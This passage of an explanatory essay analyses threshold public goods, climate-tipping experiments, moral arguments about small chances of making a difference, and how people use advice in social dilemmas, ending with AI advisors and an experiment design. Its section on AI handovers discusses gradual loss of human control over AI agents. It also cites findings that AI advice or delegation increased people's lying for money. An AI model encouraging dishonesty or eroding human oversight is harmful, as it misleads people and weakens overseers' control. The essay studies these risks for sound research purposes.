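| 3 or 4 | 8 | 10 |

A firm's contribution changes the result only if exactly two others contribute. In that case the firm is *pivotal*, meaning that its own choice decides whether the group succeeds. A loyal advisor should therefore recommend contributing only if the chance of being pivotal, multiplied by *B*, is at least *c*. If each of the others contributes independently with probability *p*, that chance is

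C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) × *p*<sup>*k* − 1</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*N* − *k*</sup>,

where C(*N* − 1, *k* − 1) is the number of ways to pick *k* − 1 contributors from the other *N* − 1 players. The chance is highest when *p* is (*k* − 1)/(*N* − 1).

For the five firms, the formula puts the chance that one firm's contribution is decisive at 6*p*²(1 − *p*)², which never exceeds 0.375. Contributing is worthwhile if that chance is at least 0.2, since 0.2 × 10 = 2, and this holds when *p* is between about 24% and 76%. Below that range the college will probably close anyway, and above it the college will probably survive without the extra firm. More confidence in the others can therefore give a firm a reason to withhold, whereas in a stag hunt it always strengthens the case for restraint.

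In one equilibrium, each of the five firms contributes with a probability of 76%. The college then survives 91% of the time, and each firm gets about 7.5 on average. In another equilibrium, no firm contributes.

### Larger groups and larger thresholds

If 101 firms share the college and it needs 51 of them, a firm's chance of being pivotal is at most 0.080, so contributing is worth at most 0.80 to the firm but costs 2. Each firm's advisor recommends withholding, whatever *p* is. With these payoffs and more than 16 firms, a college that needs a majority cannot survive on contributions that firms make independently and with equal probability. Palfrey and Rosenthal noticed that such equilibria "disappear" as the number of players grows.

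The result is milder if the number of contributors needed stays the same as the group grows. If three are always enough, the chance that the college survives falls from 91% with five firms towards 64% in a very large group. Nöldeke and Peña prove that both the chance of success and the average payoff fall as the group grows, as long as the players follow the best equilibrium in which all contribute with the same probability. With a threshold of six and a cost of a fifth of the benefit, that equilibrium exists only in groups of up to 22.

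If the college refunds the money when fewer than 51 of the 101 firms pay, a firm loses nothing by paying if the effort fails, though it is still tempted to let the others pay. In the equilibrium, each firm pays with a probability of about 48% and the college survives nearly a third of the time, whereas without refunds it never survives. A binding promise to show restraint only if enough others do would work in much the same way.

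### Telling some players to contribute and others not to

The five firms can do better if they stop acting alike. Suppose three particular firms contribute and the other two do not. Each contributor gets 8 but would get 0 by pulling out, since the college would close. The other two each get 10 but would get 8 by joining, so this is an equilibrium. Palfrey and Rosenthal showed that the same holds in general when exactly the efficient number of players contribute.

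Five loyal advisors could thus keep the college open while telling the truth, by giving three firms one recommendation and the other two the opposite. No such split is an equilibrium in the common fund, because giving always loses 0.6.

Choosing the three firms is difficult because there are ten possible trios and every firm would rather be left out. An advisor can tell which recommendation is right only if it knows what the other firms have committed to. Its own firm should contribute if two others have signed binding contracts to do so and the remaining two have refused, but not if three others have signed.

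As in chicken, firms gain by committing early to defect. If the firms decide in turn and each sees the earlier choices, the first two refuse to pay because they foresee that the last three will then all be indispensable. Those three pay, and the college stays open. With 101 firms, 50 can refuse before the rest have to pay, and a single miscount can close the college.

### Experiments with a known target

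In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested whether groups reach a target when everyone suffers if they miss it. Six players each had €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate account in each of ten rounds. If the account held less than €120 at the end, the players risked losing everything they had kept. Half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, but groups generally failed when it was 50% or 10%.

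Some of those failures made sense. Suppose the other five players each pay €20. A player who also pays €20 keeps €20 for certain. One who pays nothing keeps €40 only if the loss does not occur, which averages €4 when the risk is 90%, €20 at 50% and €36 at 10%. A loyal advisor would recommend paying at 90% and withholding at 10%, where the whole group does better by ignoring the target.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put players in groups of ten and let them exchange non-binding proposals and pledges before one round of play. Each player could buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

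Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. When the players knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten did. But when the target could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought 77 on average. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the other had a 93% chance of it. When players knew the target, 98% gave at least what they had pledged, but when they didn't, 82% gave less.

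### Why an uncertain threshold is worse than an uncertain loss

If the group is one chip short of a known target, the last chip saves its buyer €15. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is worth only €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so a chip that costs €1 returns €0.20 to its buyer and €2 to the ten players together.

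Barrett and Dannenberg later varied the width of the range in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014). Their formula implies that buying the expensive chips can be an equilibrium only if the range is no wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

| Possible targets | Return on a €1 chip to its buyer | Return to the group | Groups sure to avoid the loss |
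|---|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | €15.05 for the last chip needed | €150.50 | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | €15.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | €8.00 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | €5.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | €2.00 | 0 of 10 |

The change between the second and third rows is striking because the range grew by only ten chips. The six groups that fell short in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. The results in the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper exactly, so the two papers probably share those groups, and those rows should not count as independent confirmation of the earlier results.

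A late warning may help less than one that players have from the start. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people a ten-round game like that of Milinski and colleagues. Players who missed the target lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew at first only that the target could be anywhere from $0 to $240, then unexpectedly learned a narrower range after round five.

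| What the group knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84–$156 | $109 | 40% |
| Narrowed to $108–$132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. But the rise from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition. Only two of the ten groups given the narrow warning paid the $132 needed to be safe, which came to just $22 a player.

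### What to say when the threshold is unknown

An honest advisor in the 2012 game has to report the range of possible targets, which removes the reason to buy expensive chips. A false report could have left all ten players better off. If they all believed that the target was exactly 200, each would be willing to buy all 20 chips as long as the others did. Each would then finish with €30, including the €20 that every player received in reserve, compared with €16 if nobody bought any chips. But a player who knows the true range, and expects the other nine to buy everything, does best to buy only the ten cheap chips, for an expected €38. Because all ten players have this incentive, truthful advice undoes the arrangement that would have given each of them €30.

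An advisor still has reason to warn players about the danger when the threshold is uncertain. In earlier experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, groups with an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups with no threshold. But *Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* shows that for some distributions, even the slightest uncertainty about a common good's cost can leave it underfunded in every equilibrium.

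An advisor can look for ways to narrow the range of possible thresholds enough to change the advice. In the 2014 game, research that cut the range from 100 chips to 20 would not have done so. The advisor can also recommend rules with penalties that do not depend on where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that stay out. If a country loses more from the restrictions than it gains by free riding, joining is its best response once it expects others to join.

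### Small chances of large effects

Some philosophers argue that a tiny chance of being pivotal can still be a good reason for restraint. *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011) builds on a chapter of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and considers a shopper deciding whether to buy a factory-farmed chicken. The shop does not adjust its order after each sale, but some number of sales, *T*, must trigger an order for another *T* chickens. A shopper who doesn't know the current count has a 1 in *T* chance of causing *T* chickens to suffer, so the expected effect is one chicken suffering. The blog post *consequentialism and individual impact* (2011) describes these effects as "chunky".

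Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that people often know roughly where the count stands. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and gets rid of the rest. Richard would print 5,000 more only if sales passed 18,000. A customer who knows the sales history can be almost sure that this month's sales will not stop exactly at 18,000, so the expected effect of buying a shirt is close to zero, even though each shirt sold above that number would seem, on average, to cause one more to be printed. Budolfson thinks that slack in real supply chains often keeps individual choices from affecting producers in the same way.

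Both arguments can be right, because they depend on different beliefs about the other players. The table applies both arguments to the 101 firms and their college, which needs 51 contributors. A contribution costs 2, and the college is worth 10 to each firm.

| Belief about the other 100 firms | Chance of being pivotal | Expected gain to the contributor | Expected gain to all 101 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
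| Each contributes with a probability of 50% | 8.0% | 0.80 | 80 |
| Any number from 0 to 100 is equally likely to contribute | 1.0% | 0.10 | 10 |
| Each contributes with a probability of 30% | 0.0013% | 0.00013 | 0.013 |

The middle row is Kagan's case. The contributor has a 1 in 101 chance of bringing 10 to each of 101 firms, so the expected total benefit is 10 for a cost of 2. The bottom row is Budolfson's. The others' contributions will probably be so far from the threshold that even a firm that valued every other firm's gain as much as its own should keep its money.

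Contributing is not worthwhile in any of the three rows for a firm that counts only its own share. In the middle row, a loyal advisor would recommend contributing only if the firm valued the others' gains at least about a fifth as much as its own. The expected-effect argument is therefore about what someone who cares about others should do. It gives a selfish principal no new reason for restraint, except in small groups or where its own share of the benefit is large.

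Kagan also considers judging an act by what would happen if everyone did the same, which is close to the Kantian rule, and holding each person responsible for an equal share of the total harm. He uses neither approach, because they don't measure the difference a single act makes.

### Many small handovers to AI

A firm that replaces a few human reviewers with AI agents saves money, and the effect on people's influence over the economy is probably too small to notice. If every such step does the same small amount of damage, the situation is like the common fund. Suppose that each handover earns the firm 2 but reduces the payoff of all 101 firms, including its own, by 0.1. The firm still gains 1.9, while the damage to the group totals about 10. Each firm's loyal advisor therefore recommends the handover, and all 101 firms get the same advice.

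People's influence might hold up well until too few of them could still do the work, train successors or refuse an order, and then collapse. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, find that the shape of the curve linking total contributions to risk can strongly affect whether cooperation is feasible. A steep drop in influence at a known threshold would favour restraint, since some firms would know that their own choice could decide the outcome.

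But the firms would need to know that point very precisely. If the number of firms that must keep people in charge is equally likely to take any of *W* values, one more firm's restraint adds at most 1/*W* to the chance of success. With a benefit of 10 and a cost of 2, restraint is worthwhile for a firm only if *W* is five or less. This limit is the same for any group size, so even a hundred thousand firms would have to narrow the threshold to five possible values. An advisor that counted everyone's benefit could recommend restraint even if the range of possible thresholds were as wide as the whole group.

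Researchers could look for a threshold by comparing similar organizations that have handed over different shares of their decisions to AI agents. They could measure how often human staff successfully overrule an agent, and how long the organization takes to resume a task when its agents are switched off. If both measures worsened steadily as the share rose, that would suggest a common fund. If most organizations coped until the share reached, say, 70% and then failed abruptly, that would suggest a threshold, at least within single organizations. Repeating the shutdown test after people had taken back some of the work would show whether the loss was reversible.

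Evidence about a whole economy would be harder to get, because there is only one to observe and crossing the threshold might be the only way to locate it. Organizations also depend on each other. One firm can take a task back if it can hire trained people from its rivals, but perhaps not if those rivals have all stopped training people. Switching off the agents at many firms in one industry at the same time would therefore be more informative than testing the firms separately.

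The number of players also depends on who makes the decisions. If one company owned 51 of the 101 firms, it could keep the college open by itself. This would cost it 102 and gain its firms 510, so its loyal advisor would recommend it. A few large employers, or a government that runs many agencies, may be in that position even if most firms are not. A public register of binding commitments could show the smaller firms when one more commitment would be enough, but each would want to sign only after the others had.

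## What people do with advice in social dilemma experiments

The argument that loyal advice leads both firms to defect depends on two assumptions, that advisors recommend what the payoffs imply and that principals follow the recommendation. Experiments give reasons to doubt both.

Most of the evidence concerns talk between the players themselves. In laboratory experiments with a single round of a prisoner's dilemma, talk usually makes a large difference. It should make none to selfish players, because defecting earns them more whatever the other player says.

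### Talk between players

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) analysed 35 years of published experiments. A model of pure self-interest usually failed to fit the results, and it was worst at explaining how language encourages cooperation.

Balliet (2010) pooled 45 estimates in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* and found that communication raised cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations on average. If willingness to cooperate follows a bell curve, the average person who could talk was more willing to cooperate than about 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21) than written messages (0.46). The effect was also stronger in larger groups, where Olson expected cooperation to be hardest.

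However, some forms of communication failed to increase cooperation in *Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas*, where strangers could make public statements before playing a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. Cooperation fell when players could publicly commit to their actions. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of commitment devices, which predicts that binding statements should help.

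### Promises, group identity and reading the other player

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to separate the reasons talk increases cooperation. They recruited 334 people in Amsterdam to play one round of a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger. Each player got 8 if both cooperated and 4 if both defected, while a lone defector got 12 and the other player got nothing. Cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 4 and raised the partner's by 8, whatever the partner did.

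| Contact before the choice | Chose restraint |
|---|---|
| None (the players met afterwards) | 21% |
| Ten seconds together in silence | Only slightly more than 21% |
| Two minutes of talk, with promises banned | 43% |
| Two minutes of unrestricted talk | 77% |

Unrestricted talk raised average earnings from about 4.8 to 7.1, though any player could still have earned 4 more by defecting.

Seeing the partner in silence made little difference, so He and colleagues found no evidence that people cooperate just because they know whom they would hurt. They attribute about 74% of the total effect to people working out whether their partner was cooperative, and 26% to people not wanting to break their promises. Most players made a promise when they could, and most kept it.

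Learning that a partner will cooperate should not change a selfish player's choice. But many people are conditional cooperators, like those in Ao and Wu's model. For them the game is a stag hunt, and a conversation can give them enough confidence in their partner to restrain themselves. If breaking a promise would feel worse than losing 4, restraint becomes the dominant choice for the player who made it.

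This account does not explain everything. He and his colleagues also separately tested how much participants cared about other people's earnings. Those who scored as selfish cooperated much less than the others when they had no contact beforehand, but the gap was much smaller or absent in the other conditions.

Another explanation is that talk creates a group identity, as Dawes and two co-authors argued in 1988. Ten seconds of silence is a weak test of that idea. Two minutes of conversation might have created some group feeling even without promises, and the 74% estimate would then include that feeling in the effect of reading the partner. But conversation alone does not seem to be enough, because He and colleagues cite several studies in which talk about unrelated topics had little effect.

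### Talk with and without fines

Players who reach an agreement may still break it. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compares groups that could talk, groups that could fine one another, and groups that could do both. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) reports the yields from this line of research.

In each round, eight people divided their tokens between a shared resource and a safe private investment. As in the fishery with two boats, the more the others put into the shared resource, the less it returned per token. The group earned most if its members put in 36 tokens altogether. In equilibrium they would put in 64 and earn 39% of the maximum. With 25 tokens each, they did even worse unless they could talk:

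| What the group could do | Share of the maximum earned | After paying fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk repeatedly | 73% | 73% |
| Fine one another without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, with fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

Talking worked without any enforcement, but fines without talk left people poorer than they would have been with neither. People paid to fine those who took too much, and apparently also those they suspected of having fined them. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002) found a similar pattern in a game with a common fund, where communication raised contributions more than punishment did, and only communication significantly raised earnings. The 90% figure in the table may somewhat overstate how well fines work, because it covers only groups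 that chose to adopt them.

The size of the temptation also mattered. When people had only 10 tokens each, and so could do less damage, talking repeatedly raised the yield from 34% to 99%. With 25 tokens, they broke 13% of their agreements if they could talk repeatedly and 25% if they could talk only once.

Two other studies that Ostrom describes come closer to testing advice. Moir told players which joint strategy would earn the group the most, which changed their behaviour only in the next round. Isaac, McCue and Plott did the same in a game with a common fund, and people cooperated no more than before. Both results fit the earlier point that firm A cannot choose between 72 and 100 on its own. Players who talk to each other can find the best joint plan too, but they can also agree to follow it, see whether others keep to it, and complain if they don't.

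### Advice from people who have already played

In *Social Learning and Norms in a Public Goods Experiment with Inter-Generational Advice*, Chaudhuri, Graziano and Maitra (2006) studied advisors with a financial interest in the people they advised. Their 317 participants, in Auckland, Wellesley and Calcutta, mostly played in groups of five. In each of ten rounds, each player could put up to 10 tokens into a common fund. The experimenters doubled the total and divided it equally, so each token contributed returned 0.4 tokens to every player, as in the earlier common-fund example.

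After the last round, each player wrote advice for a successor in a new group and suggested a first-round contribution. The advisor later received a bonus equal to half of the successor's earnings. This gave advisors a reason to be loyal to their successors, though they were not experts and had played the game only once.

Some successors saw only the advice that their own predecessor had written. In the "public" version, all five received a sheet with all five messages. In the "common knowledge" version, they received the same sheet and the experimenter also read it aloud. If a group's members contribute a given share of their tokens on average, their earnings follow directly:

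| Advice | Average contribution | First round | Last round | Average earnings over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read aloud to everyone | 64.4% | 75.0% | 46.1% | 164 tokens |
| None | 50.4% | 63.3% | 35.5% | 150 tokens |
| Private | 47.8% | 67.8% | 24.1% | 148 tokens |
| On a sheet that everyone received | 37.5% | 64.5% | 9.1% | 138 tokens |

Groups with advice contributed significantly more than groups without it only when the experimenter read the advice aloud. Groups with the other two kinds of advice did slightly worse than groups without any, but the difference was not significant in Chaudhuri and colleagues' main analysis.

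They then ran another experiment to find out how much of the benefit came from reading the advice aloud. Eight new groups received identical advice on paper, and the experimenter also read it to four of them. Those four contributed 64.5% on average, and the other four 51.5%. This 13-point difference is about half the 27-point gap between the two versions in the main experiment.

The rest probably came from the advice itself, which changed from one group to the next. Over three generations, the average suggested contribution rose from 8.4 tokens to 9.3 where the experimenter read the advice aloud. It fell from 7 to 3.4 where successors only received the sheet, and their contributions fell from 38% to 15%. Small initial differences may have grown this way. Chaudhuri and colleagues count only four independent observations in the main experiment, one for each series of linked groups, so the exact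 percentages are somewhat uncertain.

### Whether advisors recommended defection

When all the successors would get the written advice but nobody would read it aloud, nearly 40% of advisors suggested contributing nothing in the first round, which was the most common advice. Fewer than 20% suggested contributing the full 10 tokens. When the experimenter was going to read the advice aloud, close to 60% suggested all 10.

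The first-round figures can make advice look more cooperative than it was. Most advisors recommended a plan for the whole game, such as giving 10 tokens at first, watching the others, and keeping most of one's tokens by the end. A loyal advisor might well recommend such a plan if the other players match the contributions they see. The plan resembles the earlier example in which firm A does best against an imperfect rival by showing restraint for eight rounds and defecting in the last two.

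Advisors also have a selfish reason to encourage everyone to contribute if the whole group will hear their advice. If all five successors give one more token, each gives up 1 and gets 2 back. If only the advisor's own successor does so, that player loses 0.6 unless the others respond. So an advisor loyal to one player can serve that player by urging the whole group to contribute. But this incentive cannot fully explain the results, since advisors whose messages everyone received on paper also had it, and many of them recommended giving nothing.

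The correlation between the advice people received and their first-round contribution was 0.35 when the advice was private, 0.43 when everyone had it on paper, and 0.65 when the experimenter read it aloud. Advice accounts for about 12%, 18% and 42% of the variation in first-round contributions, respectively. By the last round, it had no significant effect in any version. People seem to have used the advice as a starting point and then reacted to one another, much like the participants in the AI race experiment who copied their opponent's last move.

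In *Breeding Cooperation* (2010), experimenters showed later players selected cooperative messages from earlier ones, and these promoted cooperation at least as well as talk within the game. This could be useful to someone who wants a group to cooperate, but a loyal advisor could not use it freely. If earlier players had also written messages recommending defection, leaving those out could mislead a player about what others were likely to do, even if every message shown was genuine.

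### When everyone needs to hear the same advice

Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009), in *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, studied advice in a *minimum effort game*, a stag hunt for several players in which the least hard-working member limits what the whole group achieves. Everyone does best if all work hard, but one person's hard work achieves nothing if someone else doesn't work hard too. The researchers compared private advice with advice that was common knowledge or close to it.

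Whether advice is private or public should matter, as a small example shows. Suppose hard work costs each of five players 1, and each gets 2 if all five work hard. A player who thinks each of the others will work hard with a probability of 80%, independently, expects 2 × 0.41 − 1 = −0.18 from working hard. At 90% the player expects +0.31, and the break-even point is about 84%. Private advice to work hard is therefore good only if the other four are very likely to follow similar advice. If an experimenter reads the advice to everyone, each player at least knows that the others have heard it too.

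Common knowledge should not affect a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma. It helped in the game with the common fund, which is further evidence that many of those players cared about more than their own tokens. After hearing the advice, players who expected others to give more gave more themselves, and this link was strongest when the experimenter had read the advice aloud.

### AI advisors and AI group members

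Experiments with AI have so far tested parts of the problem. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied how people judge someone who follows selfish advice. Sixty people chose between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read advice from another person or GPT-4 recommending one of the two choices. A separate, representative sample of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point spent took 3 from the decision-maker.

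| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment | Points the decision-maker would lose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.41 | 16.2 |
| Selfish | 4.34 | 13.0 |
| Prosocial | 6.12 | 18.4 |

People punished selfish choices less when the decision-maker had received selfish advice, and more when the decision-maker had ignored prosocial advice. Punishment did not detectably differ between advice from a person and advice from GPT-4, although people held decision-makers more responsible for a selfish choice if they had followed the AI.

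If people in a social dilemma react in the same way, an advisor that recommends defection slightly improves the payoff from defecting, because its principal can share the blame with it. The effect in this experiment was small. Even after prosocial advice, a person who chose selfishly would keep about 82 points, compared with about 54 for someone who chose the charitable option without advice. The experiment was not a social dilemma, since the charity made no choice. The advisors also weren't loyal, since the experimenters told both the human advisors and GPT-4 which choice to argue for, and the human advisors could earn a bonus if someone followed their advice.

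The paper was not designed to measure how many people followed the advice, but it cites earlier studies that were. People who read AI advice that encouraged dishonesty lied more for money, and people making ethical decisions followed AI and human advice to a similar extent. If that also holds in social dilemmas, an AI that recommended defection could have a real effect on what players choose.

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) studied AI as a group member instead of an advisor. Their 236 participants played in groups of three people and one bot. The experimenters described the bot as either a human or an AI. Each player had 100 tokens a round for ten rounds, and each token in the common fund returned 0.375 to every player. The label made no detectable difference, and a formal test ruled out an effect of more than 5 tokens in either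 direction.

People saw only the group's total contribution, so they could not tell what the bot had done. It also made no significant difference whether the bot always gave everything, always gave nothing or matched the group's average. The result therefore provides little evidence about two firms that can each see that the other has handed its decisions to an AI. Mutzner and colleagues also cite evidence of a "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less when they believe that all their partners are machines.

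Delegation might also help in other ways. In the experiments with group funds mentioned earlier, people cooperated more when they delegated to constrained agents. A person who sets an agent's rule in advance cannot abandon it in the last round, so the constraint may matter more than the fact that the agent is artificial. However, Leib and colleagues describe people lying more for money when they delegated the decision to an AI than when they made it themselves. People lied most when they could give the AI a goal or choose its training data instead of writing explicit rules. An owner who tells an agent only to "maximize profit" may find it easier to defect than one who has to instruct it explicitly to defect.

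### How far the results count against the dominance argument

The payoffs in the dominance argument include everything the player cares about, but experimenters control only the money. If many participants in Amsterdam cared about a cooperative partner or about keeping a promise, they were not in a prisoner's dilemma, and a loyal advisor should have told them to show restraint once they trusted their partner. The experiments therefore don't refute the argument, but they show that an advisor can't apply it from a table of profits alone.

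Whether this also holds for firms and states depends partly on the stakes. In the experiment of Chaudhuri and colleagues, giving every token in every round cost a player 60 tokens, or $3, compared with giving nothing. In Mutzner and colleagues' experiment, the difference was about 42 pence. Someone who would give up a few dollars to avoid exploiting others might not give up a market or a decisive military lead. However, Sally found that the effect of money ran opposite to what self-interest predicts, so larger stakes did not simply make people more selfish over the range that experimenters had tried.

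The participants were mostly students or online workers playing for themselves. A chief executive who feels bound by a promise, however, also has to answer to shareholders, and might be replaced by someone who doesn't feel bound by it. Governments have similar problems when elections change who is in charge.

The advisors also differed from the idealized ones. Players who talk before a game have a stake in each other's choices, since each gains if the other cooperates. The advisors in the common-fund experiment had a better reason to be loyal, and many recommended defection, at least towards the end. In the chicken experiments with lotteries, people mostly followed recommendations when doing so was in their interest. This suggests that they might follow correct advice once they understood the reason for it, but would not follow it blindly.

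Having AI advisors talk on people's behalf could remove some of the benefit of communication. If He and colleagues are right that most of this benefit comes from reading the other person, two managers who deal with each other only through their advisors lose much of that information. Balliet's finding that written messages have a smaller effect than face-to-face talk is consistent with this. The advisors would need a substitute for the lost information, such as records of past conduct or access to each other's instructions.

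### An experiment that would test the claim directly

A direct test would use competent advisors that each work for only one player. Pairs of strangers could play a single round with the two firms' payoffs, 100, 112, 64 and 72, converted into money. The experimenters would randomly give an advisor to neither player, one or both, and tell everyone which it was. They could then compare the players' earnings with the earlier prediction that a firm gains by hiring an advisor but both firms lose if both hire one.

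Before giving advice, the advisor would ask its principal about trade-offs, such as how much money they would give up to avoid exploiting a partner who showed restraint. It would then recommend the best response given those aims. A second version would consider only the principal's own earnings. If the first version often recommended restraint and the second never did, people would be out of the dilemma because they care about more than their own earnings.

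The experimenters would also need:

- a group that receives an explanation of the payoffs but no recommendation, to separate the effect of understanding the game from the effect of being told what to do
- a stag hunt with T at 95, where good advisors should be able to help both players
- a version in which an experimenter announces that both advisors are loyal and competent, since private and common knowledge had such different effects in the common-fund game
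- each player's estimate of the chance that the other will restrain, both before and after the advice

Language models could serve as the advisors if the experimenters checked every recommendation against the payoffs. It would also be useful to record what current models recommend when a user describes the game and asks what to do. We can't infer this from the choices Li and Shirado's models made as players, because a model that cooperates when it plays might still tell a user to defect.

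Suppose 40% of people show restraint without advice. The experimenters would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 30%. They could run most of the test at ordinary laboratory stakes, then repeat the main comparison with much larger sums and with managers who choose on behalf of an organization.

If the advisors recommended defection and joint earnings fell when both players had an advisor, the dominance argument would have passed a fair test for those players. If people restrained themselves despite that advice, the experimenters should ask them why. They may not have believed the advice, or they may have cared about something the advisor didn't ask about, in which case the advice was wrong for them.
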